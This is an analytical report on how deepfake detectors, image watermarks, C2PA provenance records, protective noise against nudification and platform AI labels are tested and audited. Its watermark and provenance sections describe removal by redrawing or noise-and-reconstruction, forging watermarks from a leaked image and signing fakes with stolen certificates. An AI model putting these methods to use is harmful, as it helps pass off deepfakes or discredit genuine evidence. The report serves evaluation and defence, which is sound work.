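They report average drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but give no formula. The natural method is to divide each detector's drop by its original AUC, then average the results for each medium. FTCN, for instance, dropped by 0.37, which is 43% of its original 0.87. Applied to the published scores, this method reproduces the audio and image figures but gives 41% for video instead of 50%.

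These percentages also make the falls look smaller than they are. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a perfect detector that became no better than guessing would fall by only 50%. The drop in the detectors' advantage over guessing is more informative. The video detectors' average AUC fell from 0.43 above guessing to 0.05 above, a loss of 89%. The audio detectors lost 97% of their advantage and the image detectors 92%.

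Chandra and colleagues also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They tested 22 commercial detectors from seven companies, using the versions available in December 2024. The table shows the detector with the highest AUC in each group.

| Medium | Retrained open-source: AUC / accuracy | Commercial: AUC / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.82 / 75% | 0.79 / 78% |
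| Audio | 0.92 / 86% | 0.93 / 89% |
| Images | 0.73 / 69% | 0.90 / 82% |

Two versions of the paper report different results for NPR, the retrained image detector. One gives an AUC of 0.55 and an accuracy of 58%, which is lower than the accuracy of labelling every image fake. The audio results may overstate detector performance, because the labellers used commercial detectors to decide some of the labels.

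None of the detectors reached 90% accuracy, the level that Chandra and colleagues expect of human analysts. They inferred this level from how often labellers agreed. The team's leader reviewed a tenth of the files and disagreed with the original label for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio files and 9% of images. Most disagreements were about whether to call a file unknown. Two people who follow the same rules can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The labellers could also search the web for a file's source, while the detectors had only the file.

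### Hard fakes or outdated training

If a small amount of suitable training data makes a detector much better, its original failure is stronger evidence of a problem with its training than of a difficult task. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) tested this with the approach behind UFD, which adds a simple classifier to a general-purpose vision model. Chandra and colleagues had retrained UFD and got 63% accuracy, because it learned to call everything fake. Castaneda and colleagues trained on the same portion of the benchmark, about 1,160 images including those they set aside for tuning. They reached 81% accuracy, compared with 61% for always answering "fake", and an AUC of 0.89, close to the best commercial result.

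They attribute the gain to better tuning, especially of the learning rate. They also used other vision models and retrained every layer, whereas UFD normally trains only the last one. Their best detector could catch more than 30% of the fakes at a threshold that flagged no genuine images. However, the test contained only about 300 genuine images, so the actual false positive rate at that threshold could still be about 1%.

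For images, the collapse came mostly from unsuitable training. The students' detector may still fail on next year's fakes. Its training and test images came from the same year and the same collection, an advantage the commercial detectors lacked, so it may have learned features of the collection as well as signs of AI.

The results for video are less encouraging. Chandra and colleagues found that two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, and retraining cut this gap to 5.4%. But for videos with an altered object, place or body instead of an altered face, the gap grew from 17.4% to 35.5% after retraining. Detectors that look for fake faces may need a new design as well as new data to catch these videos.

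BitMind tested its April 2026 detectors on the benchmark without retraining them on it, and they had an AUC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos. The image result is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.90 of the best commercial detector in 2024. At BitMind's usual threshold, the video detector caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine clips. With a threshold that limited false positives to 1%, it caught only 24% of the fakes. BitMind had over a year of extra training data, so even a small improvement on fakes from 2024 may be weak evidence of how well it detects fakes from 2026.

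### How fast detectors decline

Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) measured the decline in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* using DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake videos of people talking to webcams. Its first version came out in August 2024 and its second in April 2025. A detector trained on the first version caught 98.7% of that version's fakes but only 64.2% of those in the second. The researchers attributed the drop to about six months of progress in making deepfakes.

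Part of the fall has causes other than progress in generation. About half of the newer fakes are avatars, a type the older version does not include. The detector's AUC on the newer version was still 0.90, so a different threshold would have caught some of the missed fakes. A detector trained on the newer version also did worse on the older one, where it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the genuine videos, an error that progress in generation cannot explain.

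Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, found a much steeper decline. In over 600 simulations, they trained small detectors on datasets from 2018 to 2024 in order of release. On datasets newer than the training data, the average AUC was about 0.5. They conclude that each generator leaves a signature that does not help detect later generators. But their 2018 dataset contains face-swapped videos, the 2023 one whole scenes, and the 2024 one pictures only 32 pixels wide. A detector would probably struggle with such changes even if all the datasets came from the same year.

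*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) gives a fairer comparison because its five detectors were trained on the same data and tested on images from 33 generators. It reports average AUCs for all 33 generators and for the 14 released after December 2024, from which the averages for the other 19 can be calculated.

| Detector | 19 earlier generators | 14 released after December 2024 |
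|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| RINE | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| B-Free | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| FOX (the paper's own) | 0.981 | 0.934 |

SPAI did not decline, while DINO-MAC lost about ten points. DINO-MAC was better than B-Free on the earlier generators but worse on the newer ones, so a buyer who relied on an old test set would have chosen the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues ran 11 trained detectors on 24 test sets. The best had an average AUC of 0.940 overall, but none exceeded 0.900 on the eight sets with the latest generators. Their own method reached 0.963 on those eight without training on fakes. It uses a model that links images to text to measure whether an image is closer to a description of an AI-generated picture or of a real one. The simplest version scored 0.957 with a recent model and 0.557 with an older one, possibly because the recent model was trained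 on more AI-generated images. If so, this method's performance will also decline unless developers keep replacing the underlying model.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examines whether a generator's age matters in itself. Across 21 generators, a detector tended to do worse on newer ones, with a correlation of −0.30. With so few generators, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.15, so the decline could be strong or absent. Release date had no significant link to the reliability of the detector's confidence scores once the analysis accounted for how well the detector did on each generator.

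In these studies, how much a detector's performance declines depends on the detector and on whether the new fakes are of a familiar type, so the results do not support a general rule such as "detectors lose ten points a year". A newsroom or platform should measure the decline for the detector and the kinds of file it uses.

### Six ways to keep a test current

A benchmark builder can include many generation methods. DF40, from 2024, contains fakes from 40 methods. The methods listed in *DeepfakeGenome* (2026) include Wav2Lip, a lip-syncing program from 2020, and HeyGen, a commercial video service. A detector that has learned only the traces of one program will do badly on the others. But the builders have to get dozens of tools running, and the whole set still becomes outdated as new methods appear. Variety also does not make laboratory fakes resemble those in circulation. BitMind's image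 detector had an AUC of 0.950 on frames from DF40, and its video detector had an AUC of 0.822 on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

Another approach is to hold out whole generators. Suppose a builder has fakes from four generators, released in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. She removes every fake made by the 2024 generator from the training data and tests on those. She gives up little besides that training data, but the detector still trains on fakes from 2025. If the 2025 generator reuses parts of the 2024 one, those fakes help the detector in a way that wasn't possible in 2024. *REALIS* (2026) includes fakes from the same five generators in its training, validation and test data and adds fakes from newer generators to the test data, so researchers can compare familiar and unfamiliar generators within one test.

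Splitting a dataset by release date keeps a detector from training on generators newer than those it is tested on. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) orders 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divides them into nine groups of four. A developer trains a detector on the first group and tests it on the second, then trains it on the first two and tests it on the third, and so on. The main score is the average of these eight tests. The detector has to be trained repeatedly, but the rules limit the training data so that a moderately complex model needs about 24 hours on one workstation. The rules also allow developers to start from a general-purpose vision model. A recent one may already have been trained on images from generators in later test groups, which would make the score too high.

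Continuously collecting files in circulation would mean repeating the work behind Deepfake-Eval-2024 every few months. It is the best way to catch new kinds of misuse and new forms of compression, but people have to research each file individually and rarely know which generator made it. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) states that the benchmark lacks fakes from the latest speech generators of 2024 and 2025, whereas Chandra and colleagues estimate that it covers every commonly used type from its year. The disagreement is hard to settle without records of how the files were made.

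Organisers can also keep a test set hidden, as Facebook did in its 2020 contest, but they then have to run every detector themselves, and outsiders can't look for wrong labels. A hidden set still goes out of date, so organisers could replace it every year and publish the old one, which would let others check its labels.

A live leaderboard replaces the files continually. BitMind draws on a competition in which some participants submit detectors and others earn money by generating media, with a bonus for fooling detectors. New generators can enter within hours. To test its April 2026 detectors on later material, BitMind used fakes from three weeks in June and July. The image detector caught 92.9%, 92.0% and 91.7% in successive weeks, and the video detector caught 78.9%, 80.5% and 81.4%. Three weeks is too short to measure a decline, and the test included no genuine files, so a detector that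 labelled everything fake would have scored 100%. The fakes that earn the bonus may also differ from those that fraudsters and abusers use.

### Fresh tests and comparable scores

When organisers replace the files in a test, they can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones. Suppose detector A had an AUC of 0.90 on the 2025 files and detector B has 0.87 on the 2026 files. B looks worse, but the new files may be harder. If the organisers run A on the 2026 files and it scores 0.80, they know that B is better on current fakes. This comparison requires a working copy of A, which the organisers may be unable to keep if A is a hosted product.

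BitMind kept old versions of its detectors and ran every version on the same recent files. Its image detector from November 2025 had an AUC of 0.842, the January 2026 version 0.891 and the April version 0.902. For video, the figures rose from 0.864 to 0.904 and then 0.936. The updates helped, but the later versions had trained on other fakes from the generators in the test, so their scores do not predict how well they would detect fakes from generators they had not trained on.

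Organisers should also keep some old files in their test sets, because people continue to use old tools. BitMind's image detector had an AUC of 0.674 on faces from Facebook's 2020 dataset, far below its 0.950 on the newer DF40 dataset. A test made up entirely of recent fakes would not have revealed this weakness.

Developers and testers also compete for the same new material, since a file used in training is no longer a fair test. Richings and colleagues found that training a general vision model afresh gave the best results, but required new fakes of about 100 people. With fakes of only a few dozen people, updating the old detector worked better. If investigators have found only 50 examples of a new kind of fake, using most of them for training may protect more people, but it leaves too few to test whether the training worked.

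### Files that nobody can label for certain

Researchers know that a fake they made themselves is fake, but they may never find out whether a file from social media is. Leaving out the files they can't label, as Chandra and colleagues did, probably removes many of the hardest ones. Suppose a detector is right about 85% of the files that people can label and 55% of those they can't. If people can't label a fifth of all files, the detector's accuracy in real use is 79%, but its benchmark score is 85%.

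The labelling rules can also favour fakes with visible flaws. If a fake image is perfect and no fact-checker has written about it, it may never meet the requirement of three signs of AI. It then ends up among the unknown files, or among the real ones if a careless news site has published it as genuine.

Wrong labels affect the scores of good detectors most. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and a detector with true accuracy a makes its mistakes independently of the labellers, its measured accuracy is

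a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 5% of labels are wrong, a detector that is always right scores 95%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%. If the detector and the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, the measured accuracy can instead be too high. This is a particular risk for the audio files, because detectors helped to label some of them.

Even a few wrong labels can distort a measurement at a low false positive rate. In the video part of the benchmark, BitMind tested its detector on 429 clips labelled real, so a false positive rate of 1% allows about four mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues checked a sample of the videos, one labeller had said real and the other fake in 2.1% of cases. If 2% of the clips labelled real were fake, about nine would be mislabelled. A detector that correctly gave those nine high scores would appear to exceed the 1% limit, and raising the threshold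 enough to meet it would make the detector miss many other fakes. Wrong labels could therefore partly explain BitMind's low figure of 24%. A platform that needs a false positive rate of 0.1% can't verify that rate with labels of this quality.

Testers could measure false positives on footage they recorded themselves and sent through the same platforms. They could then use circulating files mainly to estimate how many fakes a detector misses. They could also publish the basis for each label, so others can calculate a separate score for files with a confirmed source and correct a label when new evidence appears. The unknown files are worth keeping because a journalist may later find the original video or the person who made the fake.

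## Laboratory tests of watermarks, provenance metadata and protective image noise

Unlike detectors, watermarks, provenance metadata and protective image noise must be added to a file before it is misused. Researchers can mark their own files, alter them in known ways and check whether the safeguard survives. Because they know which files they marked, they avoid the labelling problems of detector benchmarks. It is harder to choose alterations that match what attackers do and measures that reflect what attackers want.

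### Five measurements for a watermark

A watermark can do very well on one measurement if its designer ignores the others. Gowal and colleagues point out that a robust watermark is trivial to make if it doesn't have to be invisible. A useful test therefore has to measure five things on the same watermark:

- how much it degrades the picture
- how often software detects it after ordinary handling
- how often software detects it after deliberate removal
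- how often software reports it in unmarked images
- how easily someone can forge it on an image from elsewhere

Gowal and colleagues rely mainly on human judges for the first of these, because they consider the common automated measures of picture quality unreliable.

Most watermarks hide a string of bits. The software reads the bits back and counts how many match the expected string. In an unmarked image, each bit should match half the time by luck, so the chance that at least m of k bits match is

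2⁻ᵏ × Σ C(k, i), summed from i = m to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits from k. To keep this chance below 0.01%, a 30-bit watermark needs 26 matching bits, or 87%. A 256-bit watermark needs about 159, or 62%, so it can lose a larger share of its bits before the software misses it. But packing more bits into a picture can make each one more fragile.

### Ordinary handling and deliberate removal

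*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of attack, from compression and cropping to methods designed to erase watermarks. Twenty-six of the watermarks are applied to finished images, and the image generator adds the other six during generation. The main tests used 1,000 images from each of two collections and produced more than 2.8 million altered images. The researchers set the false positive rate at 0.01%.

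They also compared 24 of the watermarks for finished images across five collections. The detection rate, averaged over all attacks, ranged from 59% on the smallest images to 72.5% on the largest. Many of these systems shrink a large image before reading the watermark, which smooths out some of the attacker's changes.

A watermark's average performance across attacks is a poor guide to its security, because an attacker can pick the attack that works best. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but a 30-degree rotation defeated many that were otherwise robust. When an AI model redrew the whole picture, detection fell towards zero for the vast majority of watermarks added to finished images. Some watermarks added during generation held up much better, but they cannot mark an existing photograph.

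Quality scores can also be misleading when an image has been redrawn. Measures that rate a picture by itself gave the redrawn images some of the highest scores in the benchmark, while a measure that compares them with the originals showed large changes. Those changes may not matter to someone spreading an invented disaster scene, but a deepfake of a particular woman has to look like her. A removal test for deepfakes should therefore check likeness as well as picture quality.

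WARP does not include Google's SynthID, so SynthID's 99.72% detection rate after ordinary handling and the near-zero rates after redrawing are for different watermarks. SynthID is also added to finished images, so it may be equally vulnerable to redrawing, but WARP's results don't show whether it is.

Contests give a better idea of what motivated people can do. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) cite the winning entry in a removal challenge at the 2024 NeurIPS conference as an example of removing watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They expect sophisticated attackers to be able to remove even the best invisible watermarks. A watermark can still identify images from the many users who never try to remove it.

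### False alarms and forged watermarks

Abud and colleagues calculated false positive rates from the bit-matching formula instead of measuring them for every watermark. They checked the formula on one watermark, TrustMark, using 100,000 unmarked images, and found only slight differences. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) ran TrustMark's own detector on unmarked images and got false positives on 5.9% to 15.3% of them, depending on the version.

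The two results are compatible because they come from different decision rules. Abud and colleagues compared the bits with a known message, while TrustMark's detector checks for any valid message. On a platform that receives 10 million unmarked images a day, a false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 5.9% would produce 590,000.

Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the expected message. This is easy if a generator puts the same message in every image, but harder if each user has a different one. If a platform checks an unmarked image against a million messages, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the image has a 63% chance of matching at least one.

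A watermark's main advantage over a detector is that it identifies the source of an image, but forgery threatens this advantage. Someone who puts a generator's watermark on a genuine photograph can make real evidence look synthetic. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers need only one leaked watermarked image to forge the watermark on others. The watermark detector scored nearly all the forgeries higher than unmarked images, with an AUC close to 1.

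The same paper reports a removal attack that defeated four watermarks, including Gaussian Shading, which had survived redrawing well in WARP. The AUC fell below 0.1, so the detector usually scored a watermarked image below an unmarked one. An unusually low score might reveal the tampering until attackers adjusted their method. The paper proposes a new watermark, so its authors had an interest in showing that older ones fail. Still, Gaussian Shading did well in one test and failed the other, which is a good reason to test each watermark against attacks designed for it as well as a standard set.

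WARP tests overwriting, which is related to forgery. Adding a second watermark of the same kind usually erased the first message. Watermarks that use a secret key could survive if the second watermark used a different key.

### What theory implies about a determined attacker

Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker can remove invisible pixel-level watermarks by adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it. Because an invisible watermark can change the pixels only slightly, enough random noise makes the marked and unmarked versions almost impossible to tell apart, and reconstruction cannot restore the lost difference. The noise also destroys detail, so the reconstructed image may differ somewhat from the original.

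The proof does not cover watermarks that affect the overall content of an image, which may be why some of those added during generation did better in WARP. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), which Young and colleagues cite in discussing text, argues more broadly that no strong watermark for AI output is possible if an attacker can judge an output's quality and keep making small changes that preserve that quality.

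Neither result shows how expensive an attack is, and the defenders' case depends on that. Gowal and colleagues aim to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. Limiting queries to the detector helps, as does giving the watermarking software only to trusted customers. With unlimited access to a detector, an attacker could keep altering an image until the detector no longer found the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company releases a detector to the public.

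Young and colleagues describe California's AI Transparency Act as requiring generator companies to offer a public detection tool and to make marks "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. They consider marks that durable technically unachievable. A regulator could more usefully require companies to report the detection rate after specified attacks, at a stated false positive rate, along with the time and money each attack took.

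### Valid signatures and true claims

The signature on a C2PA record covers the claims about the file and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A validator checks that the signature belongs to a trusted signer and that the hash matches the file. If both checks succeed, the file and the claims are the same as when the signer signed them. The claims may still be false, because a signer can attach a false statement to a file.

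Young and colleagues describe an attacker who strips the marks from an AI-generated image, takes a screenshot, and uses a stolen certificate to sign the screenshot as a camera photograph. The signature is valid, so a validator will reject the image only if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date.

They also describe the reverse trick, in which an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph, and the tool correctly records that AI modified the image. If a platform shows only "AI-modified", viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. The signature is valid and the claim is true, but the display is misleading. Showing the original picture and the edited area would help viewers judge whether the edit mattered.

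These scenarios are illustrative, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. To measure that, testers could sign a batch of files with false claims, using test certificates, some of them revoked. They would then record how many files each validator accepted and how long it kept trusting a revoked certificate.

Even a screenshot strips the metadata, but a company can keep a copy of the metadata in a database and find it again through a watermark or a fingerprint, a code designed to stay similar when a picture changes slightly. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried both on the same altered copies, and at least one worked for 69% of the images. The two methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, ISCC, so much that 62% of the images no longer matched their originals. A company that uses both should probably compute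 the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

Recovering a file's C2PA record does not fully restore trust in the file. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of results from checking metadata, watermark and fingerprint, and 20 of them give high confidence. The share of real files that would qualify may differ from a third, because the combinations are not equally likely and most files have no C2PA record.

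Even when a watermark leads to the right record, high confidence requires the hash in that record to match the file. The hash normally no longer matches once a platform has compressed the picture. To prevent misplaced trust, Young and colleagues advise developers of validation tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Many ordinary reposts would then show no provenance information unless platforms signed the new copies. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the report, warns that visible marks without secure metadata can also mislead, because people may trust a forged mark and not look further.

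### Protective noise against nudification

Until recently, researchers mostly tested protective image noise on harmless edits, such as changing the background behind a person. *BodyBench* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested it against nudification.

The edits studied use inpainting, in which the attacker marks a region of a photograph and an AI model fills it with new content. A nudifier keeps the face and replaces the body, whereas many tests of protective noise kept the person and replaced the surroundings.

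Qiwei and colleagues generated pictures of 648 clothed adults, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds. Each picture had 11 possible edit regions, covering the body, face or surroundings, combinations of these, and wider versions of the body region. The researchers applied four protection methods (PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint and DiffVax) and then tried to nudify the pictures.

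They measured three properties of the results:

- **Sexualisation:** software looked for exposed body parts and estimated the share of skin showing.
- **Naturalness:** a model trained on human preferences scored how convincing the picture was.
- **Recognisability:** face-recognition software compared the result with the original face.

The main result, the DefenseScore, uses only the first property. The body-part detector adds 0 or 1 and the skin estimate adds between 0 and 1, for a total S between 0 and 2. The DefenseScore is 1 − S/2, so 1 means the software found no nudity or exposed skin. The table gives average scores for cases where the defender had prepared the noise for the body region.

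| Protection | Attacker edits exactly that region | Slightly wider region | Widest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0.146 | 0.110 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.174 | 0.124 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.206 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 | 0.283 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 | 0.103 |

Only AdvPaint came close to preventing nudification, and only when the defender had guessed the edit region exactly. A woman posting a photograph cannot know which region a stranger will select. Widening the region counters the protection, and ordinary editing software often does this to make the edges look smoother.

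The methods' scores should be compared with those for unprotected pictures. With the exact region, unprotected pictures scored 0.489, partly because the editing model sometimes failed even without protective noise. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored lower, so pictures with their noise came out more sexualised on average than pictures with none. With the widest region, AdvPaint's score of 0.283 was poor but still well above the 0.110 for unprotected pictures. AdvPaint reduced the average sexualisation score by about a fifth, which is far from reliable protection.

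An average DefenseScore also does not give the share of attacks that failed. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the pictures showed full nudity and half showed none, or that every picture showed partial nudity. The share of pictures with any nudity would be more useful to someone deciding whether to post a photograph.

Three of the methods, PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, made faces much less recognisable. With the exact region, each lowered the face-similarity score from 0.60 without protection to about 0.10. Qiwei and colleagues do not count a distorted face as adequate protection if the body is still nude, because the attacker still has the original photograph and can restore the face.

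BodyBench also checked the measures that earlier researchers had used. One of the most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely two images match pixel by pixel. Researchers edit a protected and an unprotected copy of a photograph and compare the results. If the two differ a lot, they conclude that the protection disrupted the edit. But the noise may have changed only the background, in which case both edited images still show the woman nude. Across the BodyBench tests, PSNR had a correlation of −0.16 with the DefenseScore and accounted for less than 3% of its variation, so it gives almost no indication of whether a method prevents nudification.

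BodyBench has weaknesses too. It uses only one editing model, the old Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the designers of all four methods had tested against it. Qiwei and colleagues expect the methods to do worse against newer models. Their software sometimes misclassified protective noise as clothing, which would understate the nudity in protected pictures. The comparison also disadvantages DiffVax, whose designers trained it to protect the background. When Qiwei and colleagues used it on the body, it left clearly visible noise, so its 0.641 result would not be acceptable in practice. They conclude that designers need to test protection against the edits that abusers make, not that protection is impossible.

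### Protection against current editors

*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) tested a new protection method against two recent open-weight editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. These editors follow written instructions and do not need the user to mark a region to edit, so the defender has no region to guess. They can also place a person from one photograph in a new scene.

VETO's noise disrupts how an editing model uses details of the original image to generate the new one. The researchers tested it on 300 tasks, divided equally among general edits, defamation and graphic violence, all with synthetic source images. An AI model judged whether each edit had succeeded, and people checked the results. On FLUX.2, VETO cut the success rate from 81% to 3.3% according to the AI judge, and from 89% to 4% according to the human raters. On FIBO-Edit, the AI judge's figure fell from 58% to 10%, but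 this required tripling the maximum change per pixel.

Repeated attempts did not quickly defeat the protection. After five attempts at each task on FLUX.2, at least one edit had succeeded for 7.3% of the tasks. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, that share would have been about 16%. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and all five attempts failed on most photographs.

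Ordinary image processing did much more damage. Grebe and colleagues compressed and resized the protected pictures to imitate social media platforms. They also tested a hardened version they had designed to withstand such changes. The table gives the success rate on FLUX.2 as a share of the rate for unprotected pictures processed the same way. Visible change is a standard measure of perceived difference from the original photograph, where 0 means identical.

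| Version and strength of noise | Visible change | No processing | Compressed and resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, low | 0.054 | 4% | 102% |
| Hardened, low | 0.064 | 26% | 93% |
| Standard, medium | 0.167 | 1% | 99% |
| Hardened, medium | 0.190 | 3% | 55% |
| Hardened, high | 0.420 | 2% | 16% |

The 3.3% result comes from the standard version with low noise, which gave no protection after compression and resizing. If platforms alter photographs in a similar way, a woman who posts one with this noise would gain nothing from it. The hardened version with high noise prevented most edits, but it changed the picture almost eight times as much by this measure. The test cannot show how much protection would survive on a particular platform, because the researchers imitated the processing instead of uploading the pictures.

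Grebe and colleagues reply that protection can be useful even if some edits still succeed, and people could accept more visible noise on sensitive photographs. Their argument is reasonable if the owner knows how much protection remains after posting. They also found that noise made for one version of FLUX.2 worked on several modified versions and on a smaller model from the same family, with success rates of 1.3% to 6%. One set of noise could protect a picture against both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, but the researchers had to design it using both models. An attacker might use a different editor, including one released after the photograph went online.

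None of VETO's three task categories is nudity, so its results also do not show whether it would prevent the nude edits that BodyBench tests for. Grebe and colleagues also count an edit as failed if the person is no longer recognisable or if obvious flaws make the picture unconvincing, even when the requested content is there. A nude picture with a distorted face could therefore count as successful protection, although it would be recorded as nudity in BodyBench. Running VETO on BodyBench's synthetic adults, and sending the protected pictures through real platforms before editing them, would be a much better test of whether it could prevent this kind of abuse.

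## Field audits of labelling, detection tools and takedown

Field audits test how live services handle marked files and reports of abuse. The auditor submits content whose origin she knows, changes one factor at a time and records the response. She doesn't need the company's cooperation, so outsiders can check whether the company does what it has promised.

If an auditor changes two factors together, she may be unable to interpret the result. Suppose she uploads all her Google-generated pictures from a phone and all her Meta-generated pictures from a laptop, and a platform labels only the Google ones. Either the generator or the device could explain the difference, so she has to upload both kinds from both devices. She also has to decide beforehand how long to wait for a label and what counts as one, because some labels appear late or where few users look.

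### Labels on social platforms

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, audited AI labels on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve.

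The Washington Post ran a much smaller test the same month, reported in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried C2PA metadata, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it did so in a description they had to click to open, so an auditor who counted only labels visible beside the video would have found none. YouTube's note read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

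One video per platform is too few to estimate how often a platform labels AI content. It is better evidence of how the platform handles metadata, because platforms process uploads automatically and probably treat similar files alike. Not every missing label broke a promise. The Washington Post notes that TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use C2PA to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

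In March 2026, Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Google's generators had also begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently, which may explain some of the improvement.

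The rates cover only synthetic posts, so they leave out false alarms. An auditor could measure these by also posting genuine pictures, including a few lightly edited with an AI tool.

### Whose fault a missing label is

A label may be missing because the generator never marked the file, the mark was lost before upload, the platform cannot read that kind of mark, or the platform reads it but doesn't show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the metadata internally without displaying it.

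The IPTC, a standards body for news metadata, worked out from the March results which marks each platform seemed to read. OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA. Meta used an older, simpler metadata field that the IPTC itself maintains.

| Generator and its mark | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, simpler C2PA record | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently did not read C2PA |
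| Google, more complex C2PA record | Labelled | Missed | Apparently did not read C2PA |
| Meta, IPTC field | Missed | Labelled | Labelled some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score, but each recognised a different two of the three generators, which gives 67% if the generators supplied equal numbers of files. With OpenAI's files alone, both would have scored 100%, and with Meta's alone, LinkedIn would have scored zero. The percentage depends heavily on which generators the auditor chose. Files from one generator also tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of files suggests. Ten images from a fourth company might have revealed much more about LinkedIn than another hundred from Meta.

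Blame is hard to assign in these cases, because the problem would be fixed if either LinkedIn read Meta's field or Meta added C2PA metadata. The IPTC recommends that generators use both kinds of mark. Instagram has less of an excuse, because Meta owns it. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta's generator, Instagram missed at least 20 of those.

Sometimes the generator is clearly responsible for a missing label. According to The Washington Post, the version of Sora for software developers added neither C2PA metadata nor a visible watermark in October 2025. A platform could have fully followed its labelling policy and still missed those videos unless it also ran a detector.

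The auditor can also cause the failure. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video to his laptop before uploading it to another platform removed the metadata that many services rely on. Cropping had the same effect. In the March audit, the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared. An auditor should therefore check each file for the mark just before uploading it. The platform is at fault if the mark is present and no label appears.

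Ordinary users often save and crop files, so a test with untouched files overstates how often labels appear in practice. An audit could easily add a test with saved and cropped files, which would measure something different. Neither test covers people who remove marks on purpose. Platforms also ask users to declare AI content, which helps with honest users but not with someone posting a deepfake of a colleague.

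These findings went out of date quickly. In March, Instagram seemed not to read C2PA at all. In the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, it labelled an image from ChatGPT and the files from Google's Gemini, which suggests that Meta had changed its system within six months. A regulator relying on the March figures would have criticised Instagram for a fault it had at least partly fixed.

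### Detection tools required by law

A user who sees no label might want to check the file herself. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, originally required any company whose generator had over a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. TechInformed explains that the tool has to recognise only the company's own output. It must accept an uploaded file or a link and show any origin information it finds, without revealing personal data.

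The EU's requirements are less specific. Indicator describes both laws as requiring a public detector, but reports that only the 82 companies that signed part of a voluntary code agreed to build one. Other providers must make their content detectable in some way. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that a company can satisfy the EU's marking rule even if most people cannot read the mark.

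In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detection tools at 13 companies that passed California's user threshold according to at least one of two web-traffic services. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. The two organisations found no dedicated public tool for seven of the 13. They ran 243 tests, and only one company's tool recognised every image from that company's generator.

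The other five tools could have missed a single image or most of them, and the difference matters to a journalist deciding whether to rely on one. Indicator provides the individual results only to paying members. It needs revenue, and members can see how it ran the tests, but the paywall makes the results harder for other researchers to check and for the public to use. Releasing the error rates while charging for the analysis might be a reasonable compromise.

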